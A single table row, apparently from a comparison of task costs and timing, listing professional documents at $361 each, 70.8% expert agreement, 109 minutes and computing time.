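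| Professional documents | Yes, at $361 each | Mostly: experts agreed 70.8% of the time | 109 minutes | Computing time |
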